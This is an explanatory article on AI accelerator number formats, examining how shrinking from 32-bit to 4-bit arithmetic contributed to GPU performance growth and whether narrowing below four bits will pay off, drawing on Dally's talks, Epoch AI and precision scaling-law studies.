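# AI accelerator performance forecasts if number formats stop shrinking at four bits

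## What does a number format do for an accelerator's speed?

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google, AMD and others make rivals. The chip stores each number as a string of bits, and a number format is the rule that turns the string into a value. In 2012 accelerators did most of this arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, can do it on 4-bit numbers. Each reduction let a chip of a given size do more operations per second, so part of the speed-up that makers advertised over those years came from using less precise numbers. Anyone who extrapolates from past performance has to decide how to treat that part, because bit widths cannot keep halving for long.

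### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign. A group of exponent bits sets the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after the binary point. The digit before the point is almost always 1, so the chip does not store it. The value is

(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − offset)

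where the offset is a constant of the format that makes negative powers possible. It is 127 for the 32-bit format FP32 and the 16-bit format BF16, 7 for the usual variant of the 8-bit format FP8, and 1 for the 4-bit format FP4.

Take the number 2.6, which equals 1.3 × 2. No binary format of this kind can hold it exactly, and the narrower the format, the further off the stored value lies:

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Stored value | Error |
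|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 10000000 | 01001100110011001100110 | 2.5999999 | under 0.00001% |
| BF16 | 0 | 10000000 | 0100110 | 2.59375 | 0.24% |
| FP8 | 0 | 1000 | 010 | 2.5 | 3.8% |
| FP4 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 15% |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but fewer mantissa bits, so it covers nearly the same range in coarser steps. FP8 and FP4 also have a smaller range. FP4 has sixteen codes but only fifteen distinct values, because zero has two codes: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare it to a tiny ruler with a handful of marks. Neural networks tolerate such rounding better than most software does, partly because each output sums many products and the errors tend to cancel.

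### Matrix multiplication and peak performance

Those sums of products make up most of the computation. For each output, a typical layer of a network multiplies each input number by a learned number called a weight and adds up the results. When the layer processes a batch of input lists together, it multiplies one grid of numbers by another. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes a batch of 512 items. This takes 1,024 × 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 billion, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The guide calls this pair, the multiply-add, the most frequent operation in modern neural networks.

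Peak performance is the number of such operations a chip could do per second if none of its arithmetic units ever waited. It is a product of three factors: the number of units, the operations each does per clock cycle, and the clock rate. Nvidia's A100 chip has 108 processing blocks and runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Each block does 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and makers count a multiply-add as two operations:

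108 × 2,048 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second

A teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. When a program switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, each block can do more operations per cycle, while the clock speed and the number of blocks stay the same.

### What a halving saves

Halving the number of bits in a number halves the memory and wiring it needs. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that the energy to move a number depends only on how many bits it has, whatever those bits represent. The energy to move a number and the memory to store it therefore fall in proportion to its width.

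Multiplication gets cheaper faster than that. In binary long multiplication, every bit of one operand meets every bit of the other, and the circuit then adds up the resulting rows of partial products. Here is 181 × 211 in eight bits, followed by 11 × 13 in four:

```
         10110101
       × 11010011
 ----------------
         10110101
        10110101
       00000000
      00000000
     10110101
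    00000000
   10110101
  10110101
 ----------------
 1001010100101111   = 38,191   (8 rows of 8: 64 one-bit products)


     1011
   × 1101
 --------
     1011
    0000
   1011
  1011
 --------
 10001111   = 143   (4 rows of 4: 16 one-bit products)
```

Halving the width of the numbers being multiplied cuts the number of one-bit products to a quarter, and the energy to roughly a quarter. Dally puts the saving at fourfold for the step from 32 to 16 bits, fourfold again from 16 to 8, and "almost" fourfold from 8 to 4.

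The rule is approximate for floating-point numbers because the circuit multiplies only the mantissas, with the unstored leading 1 put back, and adds the exponents. BF16 needs an 8-by-8 grid like the first one above, FP8 needs a 4-by-4 grid like the second, and FP4 needs a 2-by-2 grid. Some parts of the calculation do not shrink. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, Blackwell still sums its products into a 32-bit result even when the inputs have four bits.

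If a half-width multiplier takes up a quarter of the area, designers could in principle fit four in the place of one. They usually advertise only a doubling of peak operations, probably because of limits on the supply of operands. Four half-width multipliers use twice as many bytes per clock cycle as the one they replace, while two use the same number. Blackwell's data paths fit this explanation. It does matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. According to Colfax Research's *CUTLASS Tutorial*, a programming guide for these units, the rows of input they take are always 32 bytes wide, enough for 32 eight-bit numbers or 64 four-bit ones. The on-chip memory that feeds them also has a fixed width, which *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) gives as 128 bytes per cycle for each processing block.

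The doubling is a design convention, however, and Blackwell departs from it in both directions. Six-bit numbers run no faster than eight-bit ones on it, and neither do four-bit numbers when a program uses the instruction that also accepts six- and eight-bit operands. On the later Blackwell Ultra, FP4 runs at three times the rate of FP8. Engineers decide how much silicon to give each format, and the bit width only constrains that choice.

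### Block scaling and the true size of a four-bit number

FP4 covers only the range from −6 to 6, while the numbers in a network may cluster around 0.01 or spread over several orders of magnitude. To handle this, block scaling software divides the numbers into short blocks, then chooses a multiplier for each block, called the scale factor, and stores it with the numbers. The scale factor stretches or shrinks FP4's range to suit the block.

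In NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, each block of 16 numbers shares an FP8 scale factor. The chip recovers each number as x = x_q × s, where x_q is the four-bit value and s is its block's scale factor (Nvidia, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*). A second scale factor, in FP32, applies to the whole matrix and keeps the block scale factors within FP8's range.

Setting that last factor aside, if the largest number in a block is 0.42, the scale should be 0.07 to map it onto 6, the top of the FP4 range. The nearest FP8 value is about 0.0703. With that scale, 0.42 becomes 0.422, 0.26 becomes 0.281, 0.10 becomes 0.105, and 0.01 rounds to zero. The older open standard MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. The smallest one that avoids overflow here is 0.125, which turns 0.42 into 0.375, an error of 11 percent, and leaves the codes for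 4 and 6 unused.

The shared scale takes up memory, and that is where NVFP4's odd size comes from. Sixteen numbers of four bits and one scale of eight bits make

(16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 72 / 16 = 4.5 bits per number

The FP32 factor adds 32 bits per matrix, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per weight in the example layer above, with its four million weights. MXFP4, with one scale per 32 numbers, comes to 4.25 bits per number. A model in NVFP4 takes up 3.6 times less memory than in a plain 16-bit format and 1.8 times less than in plain FP8, slightly short of the fourfold and twofold reductions you would expect from the name. Chen and Patel measured virtually no loss of throughput from the scaling.

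The training method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* sets the scale so that the largest number in each block just fits. Dally described a different approach, which lets a few outliers saturate so that the many small values get finer steps. He credited it with getting almost six-bit accuracy out of four bits.

### Three distinctions in performance figures

Delivered performance, the rate a program actually reaches, is below peak performance. For machine-learning training, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put it at between 20 and 70 percent of peak. Some of the loss occurs inside the tensor cores. In Chen and Patel's tests of a Blackwell chip, matrix instructions ran close to Nvidia's stated peak when hundreds were under way at once. Real programs typically keep one to four under way, and with four the rate reached at most 78 to 80 percent of peak. Slow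 memory reads can cause a much larger loss. If the example layer processes one item at a time instead of 512, it does about one operation for each byte it reads. Nvidia's older V100 chip can do 139 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from its main memory, so the layer would use less than 1 percent of the chip's peak.

Delivered performance can also rise while peak performance stays the same. Dally reported that six months of software work made the H100, the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, 2.5 to 3 times faster on an industry benchmark. When a new format raises the peak, delivered speed may rise by less. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* describes a training benchmark that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips finished 1.9 times as fast in NVFP4 as 512 Blackwell chips had in FP8. The peak rate of the first combination is about three times that of the second.

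Speed figures also differ in whether they count multiplications the chip skips. Nvidia's GPUs since the Ampere generation can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if enough of its entries are zero in a regular pattern. Dense figures count only the operations the chip performs, while sparse figures include the skipped ones and are twice as high. Makers have not always labelled which they mean. At the Hot Chips conference, Tirumala and Wong (2024) gave 40 petaFLOPS in FP4 for a Blackwell module with two GPUs, or 20 per GPU. Nvidia later said that 50 petaFLOPS from its next chip, Rubin, is five times Blackwell, which implies 10 per Blackwell GPU. The two Blackwell figures agree if the first is sparse and the second dense.

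The most important distinction for forecasts is between headline and constant-precision performance. Headline performance is a chip's peak at the narrowest format it supports, which makers like to advertise. Constant-precision performance compares chips at the same bit width. Nvidia's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* shows that single Blackwell instructions run twice as fast as Hopper's in any format the two share, but four times as fast when Blackwell uses FP4 and Hopper uses FP8. For whole chips, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the gain at 153 percent with 16-bit numbers on both, a factor of about 2.5. Comparing Blackwell's FP4 with Hopper's FP8 gives a factor of about 5. Comparing Blackwell's sparse FP4 figure of 20 petaFLOPS with Hopper's dense 16-bit figure of 0.99 gives a factor of 20, about eight times the constant-precision gain, because the two figures differ in both bit width and sparsity.

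Holding precision constant has its own weakness, because the result depends on the width chosen. An H100 does about 30 times as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on FP32 numbers. Halving the width twice would account for a factor of 4 if each halving doubled the speed. Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to other improvements that arrived with the narrow formats, especially special instructions for matrix multiplication, and to designers optimising chips for those formats. The speed ratio between two formats on one chip therefore overstates the gain from narrower numbers alone.

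Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. A fourth would leave two bits per number, enough for four distinct values. Extending a trend line through past headline figures assumes that further halvings will arrive on roughly the old schedule, which may not happen. The assumption is easy to miss because the vertical axis shows only operations per second.

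## How much of past performance growth came from narrower formats?

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), an Nvidia talk at the Hot Chips conference, compares the company's K20X of 2012, which peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with its H100, which peaks at 4,000 trillion. The talk attributes a factor of 16 in this thousandfold gain to narrower number formats. It attributes a factor of 12.5 to complex instructions, which make a chip do a whole block of multiply-adds at one command, 2.5 to finer manufacturing processes, and 2 to sparsity.

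A year later, Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the series to Blackwell's B200 chip, for a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years. FP4 raised the factor for formats to 32, and newer processes raised the factor for process technology to 3. Dally also added a factor of 2 for die area, because the B200 joins two dies, each as large as chip factories can print. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, he admitted that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" on die area.

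| Source of the gain | Factor, 2012–2022 | Share | Factor, 2012–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die area | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

Dally gave only the factors. The shares are calculated from the factors' logarithms so that they don't depend on the order in which the factors are multiplied. Shares based on units of performance added would depend on that order. In the first breakdown, if formats came first, they would raise performance from 1 to 16, which is 15 of the 999 units gained, or 1.5 percent. If they came last, they would raise it from 62.5 to 1,000, or 94 percent of the gain.

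Logarithms turn the product into a sum, where order makes no difference:

log 1,000 = log 16 + log 12.5 + log 2.5 + log 2

3.00 = 1.20 + 1.10 + 0.40 + 0.30

Measured in doublings, narrower formats account for 40 percent of the thousandfold gain. The full gain is almost exactly ten doublings, and the factor of 16 from formats is four. In the later breakdown, formats account for five doublings out of a little over twelve. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's company blog, Merritt (2023) described number representation as the largest factor.

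### Crediting energy or crediting bits

Anyone can check the totals by dividing one chip's peak by another's, but the factor of 32 is more debatable. Going from FP32 to FP4 cuts the bits per number by a factor of 8, which is three of the twelve doublings, or about 25 percent of the growth. In the earlier breakdown, going from 32 bits to 8 is a factor of 4, or 20 percent of the growth. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication on data-centre hardware, also used a factor of 4 when it reported on another of Dally's talks that year. It split the 1,000-fold gain into factors of 4 from precision, 2.5 from process and 100 from chip architecture.

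The two accounts agree on the total but differ in how much of it they credit to formats. Dally counts the energy of a multiplication, which falls about fourfold each time the number's width is halved, so two halvings give a factor of about 16. The energy figures in his 2023 slides, which are for an old 45-nanometre process, support this for the arithmetic. An FP32 multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an FP32 addition takes 0.9. With 8-bit integers, the multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and adding the product to a 32-bit sum takes another 0.1. The multiply-add therefore drops from 4.6 picojoules to 0.3, a factor of about 15. But reading a 32-bit number from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules, more than the whole FP32 multiply-add, and that energy falls only fourfold when the number shrinks to 8 bits. The more often a chip reuses each number after reading it, the closer it comes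 to a sixteenfold saving.

Dally departed from his own rule for the last halving. Another saving of almost fourfold would have brought the total close to 64, but he arrived at 32, which implies only a doubling for that step. The B200's peak rates on his 2024 slides also double, from 10 petaFLOPS in FP8 to 20 in FP4. The 32 therefore seems to combine two energy savings with one speed ratio.

The same slides allow a rough check on energy, because they report a 1,250-fold improvement in performance per watt over the twelve years. All of Dally's factors except die area should save energy, but they multiply to 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 = 2,400, nearly twice the reported improvement. If the other three factors are right, narrower formats improved performance per watt by a factor of about 17 rather than 32. But one of the other factors may be too high instead.

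Comparisons within single chips also show speed-ups of between 8 and 32 times. Epoch AI's 2023 study compared each accelerator's peak speed in narrow formats with its own FP32 peak. The average speed-up was about 8 times for 16-bit numbers in tensor cores, 13 for 8-bit integers and 18 for 4-bit integers. Most of the gain came with the switch to tensor cores, and the later halvings added factors of only 1.6 and 1.4. These averages are only a rough guide because they cover different sets of chips. On the H100 alone, tensor core speed doubles each time the storage size of the format halves, from 495 trillion operations per second in TF32 (which takes up 32 bits in memory but uses 19) to 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit ones.

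The bit count is a better guide than Dally's factor for forecasting peak performance, because the forecast depends on how much halving the number of bits once more would have added. On Nvidia's recent chips, each halving has usually doubled peak performance. Dally's factor is more relevant to estimating how much arithmetic a fixed supply of electricity can support.

Attributing a smaller factor to narrower formats does not make the rest of the growth easier to repeat. If formats account for a factor of 8 instead of 32, the remaining factor of 4 most naturally belongs to the redesign that came with them. Complex instructions and the related changes would then account for a factor of 50. Any division between the two sources is also partly a matter of convention, because they depended on each other. Lower-energy multiplication was of little use until matrix instructions had cut the energy spent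 on fetching commands.

### Chip by chip

Dally's series also shows when the halvings happened. The table below uses his peak figure for each chip and release years from Epoch AI's chip data. It splits each step into a factor for bit width, a factor for sparsity and a remainder. Dividing out the bit width is equivalent to comparing chips by operations per second multiplied by bits, a measure Epoch AI now uses for its price comparisons.

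| Chip | Year | Peak (trillion/s) | Bits | Gain on previous chip | From bit width | From sparsity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | 32 | – | – | – | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 32 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 | 5.9 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8 | 4.8 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
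| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4 | 5.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Number formats halved in width at irregular intervals, in 2016, 2018 and 2024. The largest performance gain, from the P100 to the V100, came from the introduction of tensor cores, which did nearly six times as many 16-bit operations per second as the P100's ordinary cores. The format stayed the same width in that step. The gain in the step to the Quadro RTX 8000 came almost entirely from a narrower format.

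Without the contributions of narrower formats and sparsity, the twelve-year gain falls from about 5,000-fold to about 320-fold. Even that figure somewhat overstates the underlying trend. As Dally explained in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Nvidia had designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so some of the later improvement came from redesigning a general-purpose chip for one task.

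The last three chips in the table are the ones that most current forecasts start from. Epoch AI compiles specifications from makers' datasheets for over 180 accelerators, and its figures make it possible to compare these three at a constant 16 bits, without sparsity:

| Measure (trillion/s) | A100 | H100 | B200 | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, from Dally's series | 1,248 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 3.2× | 5.0× | 16× |
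| Dense 16-bit | 312 | 990 | 2,200–2,500 | 3.2× | 2.2–2.5× | 7–8× |

The range for Blackwell reflects two versions of the chip. Epoch AI lists 2,200 trillion for the B200 sold on its own and 2,500 trillion for the faster version in Nvidia's GB200 module. The higher figure matches Dally's 20,000 once it is multiplied by 8 to account for halving the width twice and counting sparsity.

From the A100 to the H100, headline and constant-precision growth were the same, because both headline figures are for 8-bit numbers. (Dally's series leaves out the 4-bit integers that the A100 also supported.) From the H100 to Blackwell, headline growth was about double the growth at constant precision. The share of growth that came from narrower formats therefore depends on the period measured. It was zero for the first step, 43 percent for the second, and 25 percent, or one doubling out of four, over both.

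That calculation applies to users who already ran models on 8-bit integers in 2020, but developers then mostly trained in 16-bit or wider formats. A developer who moved from BF16 on the A100 to FP8 on the H100 saw the dense peak rise from 312 trillion to 1,980 trillion operations per second, a factor of 6.3. FP4 on Blackwell, at 10,000 trillion, would raise it fivefold again. The total increase is a factor of 32, or five doublings. Narrower formats account for two of the five, so their share for training is 40 percent. This happens to match Dally's figure, although it counts only the reduction in bits.

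### Growth rates at a fixed width

Comparisons between landmark chips depend heavily on which chips one picks. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tried to avoid this by using Nvidia's whole data-centre range. Their group, MIT FutureTech, collected specifications for 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted each measure to a curve of constant exponential growth:

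Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is peak performance, t is the year, α sets the starting level and β is the continuous growth rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, which ordinary least-squares regression can fit. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For dense FP16 they found growth of 62.3 percent a year, which corresponds to a β of 0.484 and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.484 = 1.43 years. Counting sparsity shortens the doubling time to 1.27 years.

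They also ran the regression on only the best GPU of each year, chosen by average peak performance across 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats. Performance in this group grew 68.7 percent a year, doubling every 1.32 years. They left out FP8 and FP4 because peak performance usually doubles when the format's width halves, so the trends in those formats should follow from the 16-bit trend.

Del Sozzo and colleagues wrote partly to correct what people call Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. In a 2024 keynote, Huang said that performance had grown more than a thousandfold in eight years, from the P100 to Blackwell (The Decoder, 2024). They point out that his figure compares 19 trillion FP16 operations per second with 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second. It implies growth of 138 percent a year and a doubling every 0.8 years, nearly twice the rate they found. They consider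 it questionable to mix precisions when describing the past and plainly wrong when predicting the future, because bit widths cannot keep falling.

The criticism is sound, but mixed precision doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Dividing Huang's figure by 4 for bit width and 2 for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times, which is still a doubling every 1.1 years. Most of the remaining difference from the study's 1.32 or 1.43 years probably comes from the periods covered, since Huang's eight years begin with the last chip before tensor cores and the study's eighteen years include a slower decade.

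The study's FP16 series also contains one change of format. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016 and had to emulate it in software, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the FP32 rate for all the earlier chips. They defend this as the speed a user would actually have got, but it means the series includes a doubling that came from the switch to FP16. At their rate, performance doubles about 12.6 times in eighteen years. Removing one doubling lengthens the doubling time to roughly 1.55 years, perhaps a little more, because a jump near the middle of a series strongly affects the slope of a fitted line. Their FP32 series, which doubles every 1.67 years, has a similar flaw because from 2020 it uses tensor-core rates for TF32, which has 19 working bits.

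Epoch AI estimates much slower growth. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of 36 percent a year in 16-bit operations and a similar trend in 32-bit ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the gap arises because Epoch AI includes chips from many makers, some of them rarely used, and separates tensor cores from ordinary cores. The MIT group combines the two kinds of core because, it argues, they compete for the same space on the chip.

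The second difference matters more for forecasts. Epoch AI treats the gain from tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, about tenfold over FP32, as separate from a slow and steady trend. At that trend's rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, a tenfold gain would take almost eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues include the same gain in their trend. Anyone who extends their trend therefore assumes that advances as good as the tensor core will keep coming.

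Epoch AI's chip data, which now run to late 2025, show how much this choice affects the result. The V100 of June 2017 did about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its tensor cores, and the B300 of August 2025 does 2,500 trillion, a doubling every 1.9 years. Starting one chip earlier, with the P100 and its 21 trillion, shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years, close to the MIT result. Both calculations use 16-bit performance, so narrower formats don't explain the difference. The B300 contains two dies, so performance per die has doubled more slowly since the V100, about every 2.4 years.

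Another drawback of measuring progress in a fixed format is that chipmakers can neglect that format. Outside the tensor cores, the B200 does 62 trillion FP32 operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100's 67 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance has been falling since it peaked with the H100 in 2022. Nvidia has evidently moved silicon from these formats to the ones AI developers use, so a trend line through either would understate what its engineers achieved. The 16-bit tensor-core figures are less affected by this problem, but they probably don't escape it entirely now that designers prioritize FP4.

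The evidence supports a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.4 years for growth without narrower formats, compared with 0.8 years for Huang's headline figures. Most of that range comes from how one treats the tensor core and the second die. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own rates will last. They write that many of the improvements came from short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish, and give reduced precision and multi-die GPUs as examples.

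## Will the narrowing stop at four bits?

Del Sozzo and colleagues call it "implausible that such bitwidth improvements could continue", but Dally expects them to. At his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture in May 2026, the moderator asked what comes after FP4, and Dally replied that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits". He said he couldn't discuss some of the options because they would appear in upcoming GPUs. NUS Computing, which hosted the lecture, also reports in *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) that he sees room for progress beyond FP4.

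Neither side offered much support for its claim. The MIT group gives the claim half a sentence in its introduction and supports it only by noting that narrower formats can do less. Dally has presumably seen Nvidia's unreleased designs, but he also has an interest in promising faster chips. He didn't say whether the coming chips will multiply numbers narrower than four bits or only store them. The difference matters for performance forecasts because storing narrower numbers doesn't raise peak performance.

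### How much narrower numbers can get

Only two halvings remain after FP4, which has 16 codes. A two-bit format would have four codes, and a one-bit format would have two. If each halving doubled peak performance, as past halvings usually have, the two together would multiply it by 4. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 took twelve years, so at the same average pace the last two would be complete by about 2032.

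The memory saving would be less than fourfold because of the scale factors. If two-bit and one-bit formats kept NVFP4's overhead of half a bit per number, they would take up 2.5 and 1.5 bits per number. Going from NVFP4's 4.5 bits to 1.5 would reduce memory use by a factor of 3.

Another popular format, ternary, falls between one and two bits. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information if the three values are equally likely. Software usually stores each weight in two bits, because values that don't line up with whole bits are slow to unpack.

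Dally added that even one bit is not a hard limit, because arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each. It turns a sequence of symbols into one fraction between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and, for each symbol, narrows it to a share equal to that symbol's probability. A smaller interval takes more digits to specify, so common symbols, which barely shrink it, add less to the encoded length than rare ones. A sequence with probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits in total.

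Suppose that 90 percent of a ternary network's weights are 0, and 5 percent each are 1 and −1. A run of nine zeros and a single 1 has this probability:

0.9⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.019

log₂(1/0.019) ≈ 5.7 bits for ten weights, or 0.57 bits per weight

Arithmetic coding saves space only when some values are more common than others. If half the weights are 1 and half are −1, in random order, each still takes a full bit. The codes also vary in length, so a chip has to turn them back into ordinary numbers before it can multiply them. Arithmetic coding can therefore shrink a model in memory, but it doesn't help the multipliers.

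Later in the session, an audience member doubted that number formats could support another ten-million-fold increase in computing power. Dally granted that the step after FP4 would be harder than the early ones but thought there was "still room for a bunch of doublings". He may have meant GPU performance in general. If he meant formats alone, more than two doublings would require less than one bit per number, which is possible only in storage.

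### Storing narrow numbers and multiplying them

A chip can keep weights in memory at one or two bits each and expand them to a wider format just before multiplying. This helps most in decode, when a language model produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip reads all the weights it uses from memory, and with few users this takes longer than the arithmetic. Halving the weights' size then nearly doubles the speed. When the chip serves many users at once, it reuses each weight for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

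Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, calculated where that happens on Nvidia's L40S, a GPU for running models. They stored weights at 4.25 or 1.25 bits, including scale factors, and expanded them to 16 bits for the multiplication. In theory, the computation runs up to 3.8 times as fast with 4.25-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, and up to 12.8 times as fast with 1.25-bit weights, but the advantage disappears once a batch exceeds 418 items. In tests, the speed-ups were 3.7 and 7.6 times for a single item and had disappeared by a batch size of 256.

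Raising peak performance requires narrowing activations as well as weights, because tensor cores need both operands in a narrow format. An activation is a number that one layer passes to the next. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so developers can take their time rounding them, but the chip has to round activations as it computes them.

Ternary weights could be a partial exception. Multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 only means negating, dropping or keeping a term, so a purpose-built circuit could work without multipliers even if the activations had eight bits. But it would still have to move and add those activations, and today's tensor cores do not work this way.

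### Does it pay to multiply below four bits?

Researchers have tried to answer this with precision scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a language model will be from its size, its training data and the width of its numbers. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, set the pattern. They trained 465 models at widths from 3 to 16 bits and fitted the results to

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

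Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. N_eff is the effective number of parameters, meaning the number of 16-bit weights that would do as well. When all numbers have P bits, it is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where N is the real number of parameters and γ is another fitted constant. The cube appears because rounding does separate damage to the weights, the activations and the cached attention data, which are the intermediate results a model keeps about earlier tokens.

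Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute is proportional to N × D × P. Under that assumption, the best width is the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit, which in their fit was 7 to 8 bits regardless of the compute budget. Below four bits, a model would need to be more than four times larger to reach the same loss, so they suggested that training formats may have to stop narrowing at four bits.

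Most of their models were small, with 30 to 220 million parameters, though they checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. They fitted the law to models trained in integer formats. When they trained in floating point instead, the law held up well down to four bits, where results for the two kinds of format began to diverge. They described their results as suggestive rather than prescriptive. Maskey and colleagues later objected that the study had left out block scaling, the technique that makes four-bit formats usable.

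Later work moved the best width down to four bits but not below. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) summarised each format by a single multiplier, the value of one narrow parameter compared with a 16-bit one. The paper reports it with only the weights narrowed and with both weights and activations narrowed. The size column below shows how many effective parameters fit into the same memory, as a multiple of the number that fit with 16-bit weights. The last column, calculated here, makes a similar comparison for arithmetic and assumes that each halving of the width doubles the speed.

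| Bits | Multiplier, weights only | Gain for equal memory | Multiplier, weights and activations | Gain for equal computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 0.857 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.923 | 3.7 | 0.747 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 5.6 | 0.289 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 7.5 | 0.067 | 1.1 |

The gain keeps growing all the way to one bit if only the weights are narrowed, but it peaks at four bits if both operands are. A two-bit parameter is then worth 0.289 / 0.747, or about 39 percent, of a four-bit one, so two-bit arithmetic has to run at least 2.6 times as fast as four-bit arithmetic to be worth using, which is more than the usual doubling. Frantar and colleagues found that two bits would be better than four if each halving of the bit width cut the resources needed for multiplication to a quarter, as it does in theory. But data paths have so far kept chipmakers from turning that saving into speed.

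The break-even figure of 2.6 depends on the training method, and better methods could lower it. Frantar and colleagues used a simple one that rounds the numbers in each step and updates the unrounded originals. *QuEST* (2025) presented a method that can train models with one-bit weights and activations. Even so, it found that four bits worked best when models had equal size in memory and equal training compute, provided there was enough data. For a 14-gigabyte model, the threshold was about 30 training tokens for each 16-bit parameter that would fit in that space, well below what developers now use.

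Four bits may even be too few to use throughout a model. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error of a four-bit model fell significantly when the input to one layer in each block of the network stayed at eight bits. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, conclude that the best bit width increases with the training budget. They did 375 training runs on models of 280 to 910 million parameters, using BF16, NVFP4 and the eight-bit block format MXFP8. In one comparison, the best all-NVFP4 recipe ended with a loss 1.07 percent higher than BF16's.

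Earlier scaling laws treat rounding as a loss of effective parameters or data, which a developer can make up for with a larger model or more training. Kim and colleagues add an error that no amount of scaling removes. In their example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. Training keeps flipping the weight between 0 and 1, so that it equals 1 a quarter of the time. The weight averages 0.25, but the model only ever uses 0 or 1, and the weight's mean squared error is three times what it would be if it stayed at 0.

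As models grow, other sources of error shrink while this one stays, so the accuracy gained from wider numbers eventually outweighs the lost speed. If NVFP4 runs 3 times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, then under their law MXFP8 is the better choice for computing a model's output in training runs above about 10²⁰ operations. Above about 5 × 10²², it is also the better choice for computing the corrections to the weights. The second threshold is a long extrapolation, at about 250 times the size of their largest run, and it would be higher if NVFP4 had a larger speed advantage. They tested nothing narrower than four bits, but the permanent error would presumably be larger there.

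None of these studies found that multiplying in fewer than four bits is worthwhile given the speed-ups chips have usually delivered. But the models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones, and the best width has already fallen from 7 or 8 bits to 4 as methods improved.

### Does it pay to store below four bits?

The case for narrower storage is much stronger. *ParetoQ* (2025), a comparison of rounding methods at very low widths, found that ternary, two-bit and three-bit models performed comparably and often beat four-bit ones in the trade-off between width and model size. One-bit models lost significant accuracy.

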